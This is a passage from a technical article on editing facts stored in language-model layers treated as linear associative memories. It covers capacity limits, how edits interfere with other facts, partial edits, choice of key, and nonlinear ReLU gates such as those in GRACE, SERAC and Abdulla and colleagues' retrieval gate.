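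These results assume that each output belongs to only one input, which isn't true of facts in a language model. Nichani and colleagues note that without this condition the capacity may be as low as d. Suppose 1,000 facts in the 1,000-dimensional outer-product memory share the answer "Paris". Their overlaps with an unrelated key change the score for "Paris" by a random amount that is typically about 1, as large as the score of a correct answer. A thousand edits that all insert "Rome" would do the same to the score for "Rome". A thousand edits with different answers would spread the change over many outputs, so no single wrong answer would gain as much.

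A memory close to its limit has little room for further changes. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) derived the same capacity using methods from statistical physics and found that an optimal memory reaches it by raising the correct scores only just above the strongest competing ones. A small shift in these scores could then change the answer, though the same shift would be harmless in a memory with more spare capacity. Nobody seems to have measured how close the edited layers of real models are to such a limit.

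Past the limit, the right output can still rank near the top. A memory with 1,000 dimensions can keep it in the top tenth for nearly all of about 246,000 associations, according to Barnfield and colleagues' formula. They suggest this is useful if later layers refine the result.

The algebra of a single matrix therefore does not explain why a few edits cause wrong answers. Unlike these memories, real models have correlated keys, shared answers and later layers. Editors also search for a target vector rather than simply replacing one output vector with another, and the target often pushes the model towards the new answer much more strongly than necessary.

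### Ways round the bound, and what they cost

An editor can reduce interference by writing only part of δ. Writing half of it halves the shift in every other value and reduces the total squared change to a quarter. As with MEMIT, the edited fact's own shift shrinks in the same proportion, so the edit still works only if half of δ is enough to make the new answer the most likely one. Editors that search for a target well beyond that point can scale δ down somewhat, but a weaker edit may fail on rephrased prompts.

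The choice of layer or token also matters because the minimum interference is lower when the edited key has high leverage. The way Tian and colleagues cut long texts is one example, though their theorem does not show how much interference must remain. For ordinary facts, an editor could read the key after the relation instead of at the subject's name, so that a person's birthplace and employer no longer have nearly the same key. But this key also depends on the wording of the prompt, so keys that separate facts well may also separate different phrasings of the same fact.

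A gate avoids the bound by making the change nonlinear. In the three-key layer, any change to the matrix that adds δ to the output for (1, 0) also changes the other two outputs, by a total squared amount of at least ½‖δ‖². Suppose we instead keep the matrix fixed and add one ReLU neuron with input weights (1, −1) and output δ. Its activations for the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 1, 0 and 0, because the ReLU turns the −1 for (0, 1) into zero. The neuron therefore adds δ to the output for (1, 0) and leaves the other two outputs unchanged.

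A threshold can separate the edited key from all the others even when keys greatly outnumber dimensions. If the keys are all different but have the same length, the edited key has a larger dot product with itself than with any other key, so a threshold just below that value excludes the rest.

The threshold can also exclude rephrasings of the edited fact. Suppose a new wording produces the key (0.8, 0.3). The neuron above adds half of δ for this key. A stricter neuron, which computes ReLU(2x − 2y − 1) for the key (x, y), adds all of δ for the original key but none for the new wording. A gate that depends only on the subject's key cannot reliably separate two facts about that subject, because their keys are nearly identical.

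Several editors use gates outside the original matrix. GRACE does this but misses nearly all rephrased prompts. SERAC stores the edits separately and trains a classifier to decide which prompts they apply to. Hu and colleagues say that editors with a separate memory usually generalise poorly and need more storage as edits accumulate.

Abdulla and colleagues' gate checks whether one stored fact matches the prompt clearly better than the others, using the best match's share of all the matches as its score. If one does, the stored answer replaces the MLP's output at that layer. Otherwise, the MLP runs as before. In a memory of 4,096 artificial keys, the score was at most 0.01 when the gate compared a query with every key, even if the query was an exact copy of a stored key. When the gate compared queries with only the 32 closest keys, the score rose to between 0.08 and 0.26 for stored queries,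 against 0.03 to 0.04 for new ones. The score separated the two groups perfectly, even when random noise altered the stored queries, but real rephrasings may be harder to recognise than these noisy copies.

A gate also changes the kind of error that remains. A linear edit applies a small share of δ to many unrelated facts, and later layers may absorb these small changes. When a gate wrongly accepts an unrelated prompt, it applies most or all of the edit to that prompt.
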